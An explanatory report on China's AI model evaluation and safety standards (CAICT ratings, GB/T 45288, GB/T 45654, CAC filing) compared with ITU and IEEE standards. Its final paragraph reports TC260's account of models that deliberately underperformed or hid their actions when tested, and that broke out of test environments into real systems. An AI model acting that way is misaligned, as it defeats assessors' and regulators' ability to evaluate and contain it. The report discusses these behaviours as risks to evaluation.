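A Chinese developer can hold a CAICT rating, test its model against a national standard and file its service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and each of these involves a different document. The national standard for large models, GB/T 45288, covers some of the same subjects as the CAICT series. GB/T 45654, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets safety requirements for generative AI services and supports filing with the CAC. Outside China, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has a framework, F.748.77, and the engineering association IEEE has a standard, IEEE 3378-2025.

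| Document | Issuer | What it assesses | Method | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The CAICT series | AIIA | Development, capability, application and trustworthiness | Unconfirmed | Voluntary |
| GB/T 45288.2-2025 | National standards authorities | What a model can understand and generate | Test questions, human scores, other models as judges | Recommended |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | National standards authorities | Safety of a public generative AI service | Samples of data and answers, checks on procedures | Recommended, but supports compulsory filing |
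| ITU-T F.748.77 | ITU | Foundation models | A common workflow and general criteria | Voluntary |
| IEEE 3378-2025 | IEEE | Large deep learning models | Tasks, metrics and requirements | Voluntary |

### The national large-model standard

Work on a national testing standard became public in July 2023 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. *Large scale model testing standard set for China* (Wang, 2023) reports that the Shanghai artificial intelligence innovation center headed the drafting team, with Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, iFlytek, 360, Huawei Cloud and China Mobile as joint leaders. Part 2 of the standard, on evaluation, came out and took effect on 28 February 2025.

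The CAICT series is older than the national one, with its Part 4 dating from 2022, but there is no sign that the national drafters used it. The Standardization Administration of China's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model—Part 2* (2025) cites four documents, all national standards. Its dozens of drafting organisations include the companies from the 2023 team but not CAICT. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), another institute under MIIT, is listed first.

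CESI calls GB/T 45288 China's first national evaluation framework for large models, according to the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. "National" refers to who issued the standard, so the claim is consistent with there being an earlier alliance series. SESEC also gives 29 December 2025 as the publication date of the first three parts, but the February date on the cover of Part 2 is better evidence.

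Part 2 describes 46 typical tasks, 30 for understanding and 16 for generation, and the assessor chooses among them according to the type of model. A text model starts with 12 basic tasks, such as answering questions, summarising and translating. If it passes, it can attempt five advanced ones: mathematics, long documents, explaining code, writing code and producing structured data. But Part 2 sets no pass mark for the basic tasks, so two assessors could disagree about whether a model should go on to the advanced ones.

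The assessor needs at least 200 test items for each ability, runs the test three times and averages the results. This is a small sample for comparing good models. If a model answers 85% of 200 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.049,

or five percentage points either way. Running the same questions three times evens out random variation in the model's answers, but does nothing about the luck of which questions the assessor picked. A rival that scores 88% may be no better.

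Human raters score open-ended answers on eight qualities, including truthfulness, consistency and harmfulness, much as they do under the Internet Society of China's standard. Harmful content includes anything contrary to China's "core socialist values". An assessor can also use another large model as the judge if people review the process.

Harmfulness is a small part of the method in Part 2 of GB/T 45288, and Part 2 doesn't examine a developer's infrastructure or how it protects customers' data. Part 2 is therefore much closer in subject to the capability part of the CAICT series than to Part 4 of that series. The other published parts of GB/T 45288 overlap with the CAICT series in different areas. Part 1 sets requirements for computing resources, tools, data and industry applications, while Part 3 grades the maturity of services built around large models.

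### CESI's compliance assessment

CESI tests models as well as drafting standards. The Decoder reports that models from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and 360 were the first four to pass its "large model standard compliance assessment", which covered generalisation, intelligence and safety across text, speech and images. They probably passed in late 2023, more than a year before Part 2 of the national standard came out, so CESI could not have used the final text, though it may have used a draft.

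Passing CESI's assessment is more like getting a CAICT certificate than completing a filing. Baidu's ERNIE Bot had already launched that August and reached about 100 million users, although The Decoder's headline, which calls the four models "politically approved", makes the assessment sound like permission to launch. The assessment raises the same concern about conflicts of interest as CAICT's certificates, because all four developers, or companies in the same groups, later helped CESI draft Part 2.

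### The safety standard behind filing

GB/T 45654 took effect on 1 November 2025. It mainly targets generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports the authorities' work on filing, registration, testing and evaluation. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, oversaw the drafting. CESI again heads the list of drafters, which again does not include CAICT.

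Some of these requirements have numerical limits, unlike most of the safety indicators in the Internet Society of China's standard. Before collecting training data from a source, a provider must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the provider can't collect from that source. The provider must also repeat the check on the data it collects.

The Standardization Administration of China requires at least 90% of a model's raw answers, before any filter removes bad ones, to be free of 31 listed types of risk. A provider can't reach 90% by making the model refuse everything, because the standard requires the model to answer all questions except those that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal or unhealthy content.

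Other requirements are harder to check. For example, providers must use "technical measures" to make answers more accurate, but the clause on accuracy sets no minimum. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

The standard is only recommended, but filing is compulsory for the services it mainly targets. A provider that ignores the standard may struggle to show the CAC that its service is safe enough.

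### Rated but not filed, filed but not rated

A developer with CAICT's top rating, Level 4+, for a multimodal model still has to file with the CAC to offer the model to the public as a chatbot that can shape opinion. The rating might help persuade customers, and some of the evidence behind it might be useful in a safety assessment, but CAICT can't waive the CAC's requirement.

The developer might not need to file if it sells the model to a factory whose engineers use it to diagnose machine faults, because GB/T 45654 defines a generative AI service as one that provides content to the public, and this use is internal. The rating could then matter more than the filing, since the factory mostly wants to know whether the model can read its diagrams.

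Now suppose a second developer has filed its chatbot but never asked CAICT to test it. The lack of a rating doesn't stop it from serving the public. But a bank choosing a model to write software would learn little from the filing, because a model can avoid the listed risks and still write code that doesn't run. If the bank's tender required a CAICT certificate, the developer would lose the sale despite having met its legal duty. A buyer of a public-facing product should therefore ask about both the rating and the filing.

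### Standards abroad

ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment* describes a group of standards for evaluating foundation models. F.748.77 sets out an assessment workflow and general criteria such as accuracy, reliability, security and applicability. F.748.74 covers multimodal models and uses metrics such as BLEU and word error rate, which measures mistakes in transcribed speech. Another ITU project measures how quickly a service produces text and how long a user waits for the first token.

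ITU's benchmark framework has clear similarities to Chinese work. It divides abilities into understanding, generation and reasoning, as the Internet Society of China does, and its two measures of speed also appear in CAICT's evaluation of token services. Chinese experts may have brought these ideas to ITU, but the similarities are weak evidence of copying because these are obvious ways to test a model.

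IEEE approved the project for its *Standard for Framework and Process for Large-Scale Deep Learning Model Evaluation* (2025) on 29 June 2023, eight days before China's national drafting team was announced. Its board approved the finished standard, IEEE 3378-2025, on 10 September 2025. The standard specifies the tasks a large model can support, along with metrics and requirements for evaluating them.

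Neither ITU nor IEEE mentions the CAICT series when describing these standards, and no evidence confirms that any of them is based on it. A shared drafter or matching text would be stronger evidence of a link than a shared subject.

Chinese and international drafters borrow from each other. SESEC reports that experts from Alibaba Cloud were using the framework of an international standard, which they were also helping to write, for a proposed national standard on generative AI risks. However, an Alibaba Cloud expert expected to change the technical details substantially to suit China. If the CAICT series influenced a standard abroad, its requirements might not have been kept either.

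### How an alliance text could become official

The main plan for China's AI standards is the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which MIIT issued with the CAC and two other government bodies. It calls for more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026. The standards it lists for large models cover general technical requirements, evaluation metrics and methods, service maturity, and the evaluation of generated content.

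The first three items correspond to Parts 1, 2 and 3 of GB/T 45288, which was already in preparation when the guide came out. This leaves less room for a national version of the capability part of the CAICT series. A national version of the trustworthiness part may be more likely, because the guide separately calls for ways to evaluate the robustness, reliability and traceability of AI. The guide doesn't name the AIIA series or explain how an alliance text might become a national standard.

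Two other cases show that a less official document can become the basis for a national standard or project. TC260's technical guidance on generative AI safety, published in February 2024, became the basis for GB/T 45654 about 14 months later. SESEC describes a national project on how well companies use AI, which builds on an association standard from January 2025. In both cases, the same committee was responsible for the earlier text and the national one. CAICT lacks this advantage for large models, because CESI runs the secretariat of the national AI subcommittee that handles GB/T 45288.

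CAICT is better placed to turn the series into an industry standard. MIIT's plan for its AI standards committee gives the secretariat to CAICT, and the committee's proposed scope includes most of what the series covers:

- testing and evaluation, and foundation models, which would suit the capability part;
- datasets and software platforms, which overlap with development;
- the maturity of applications;
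- risk, ethics and security, which are close to the subject of Part 4.

The plan also provides for closer contact with industry alliances, but the stated purpose is to train companies to follow standards, not to collect drafts from the alliances.

The committee was active by November 2025. It had eight working groups and more than 500 member organisations, according to the World Internet Conference's *全球人工智能标准发展报告* (2025), a report on AI standards whose lead authors included CAICT's Wei Kai. Whether the secretariat went to CAICT as planned is unconfirmed.

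To use this route, CAICT or another member would have to propose a project based on the alliance text and get it through MIIT's planning process. CAICT can get its own drafts approved, as it did with the large-model platform standards of 2026, but there is no evidence that those standards began as parts of the series.

### Changes in 2026

At the end of 2025, drafters were working on Part 4 (computer vision) and Part 5 (multimodal models) of the national large-model standard. They were also preparing guidance documents on models for code and speech, and on methods for testing video models. The multimodal part could eventually compete with the standard behind CAICT's Level 4+ rating. Whether any of these documents came out in 2026 is unconfirmed.

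China issued more than 40 national AI standards between the start of 2025 and June 2026, according to TMTPost's *2025年至今中国已经研制发布40余项人工智能国家标准*. Much of the newer work concerns products rather than models. In April 2026, the standards authorities approved 16 guidance documents, including one that grades how intelligent a device is (*关于批准发布《人工智能终端智能化分级 第1部分：参考框架》等16项国家标准化指导性技术文件的公告*, 2026). In May, TC260's AI safety group discussed another 16 proposed standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

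A planned standard on the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, may be a more important change for developers. It is listed first in the Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), a plan for 29 mandatory standards. China already has a mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content. If the agent standard goes ahead, companies will have to follow it even if they don't want a certificate, unlike the CAICT series or GB/T 45288.

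TC260 also revised its general guidance on AI risks, releasing *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September, after versions in 2024 and 2025. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes and companies helped write it under the CAC's guidance. The new version has separate sections on the risks of agents, of robots and other AI with a physical body, and of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

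The framework isn't binding. In an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, described it as a yardstick that regulators can use to supervise companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that the previous version might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. The plan for a mandatory agent standard fits that prediction but doesn't prove that the framework led to it.

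Citing industry reports, TC260's framework describes models that recognised they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done to get a more favourable result. It also describes models that broke out of their test environments and into real systems to improve their scores. This warning applies to every evaluation that relies on tests, because an assessor could follow a standard perfectly and still certify a model that behaves differently once customers use it.
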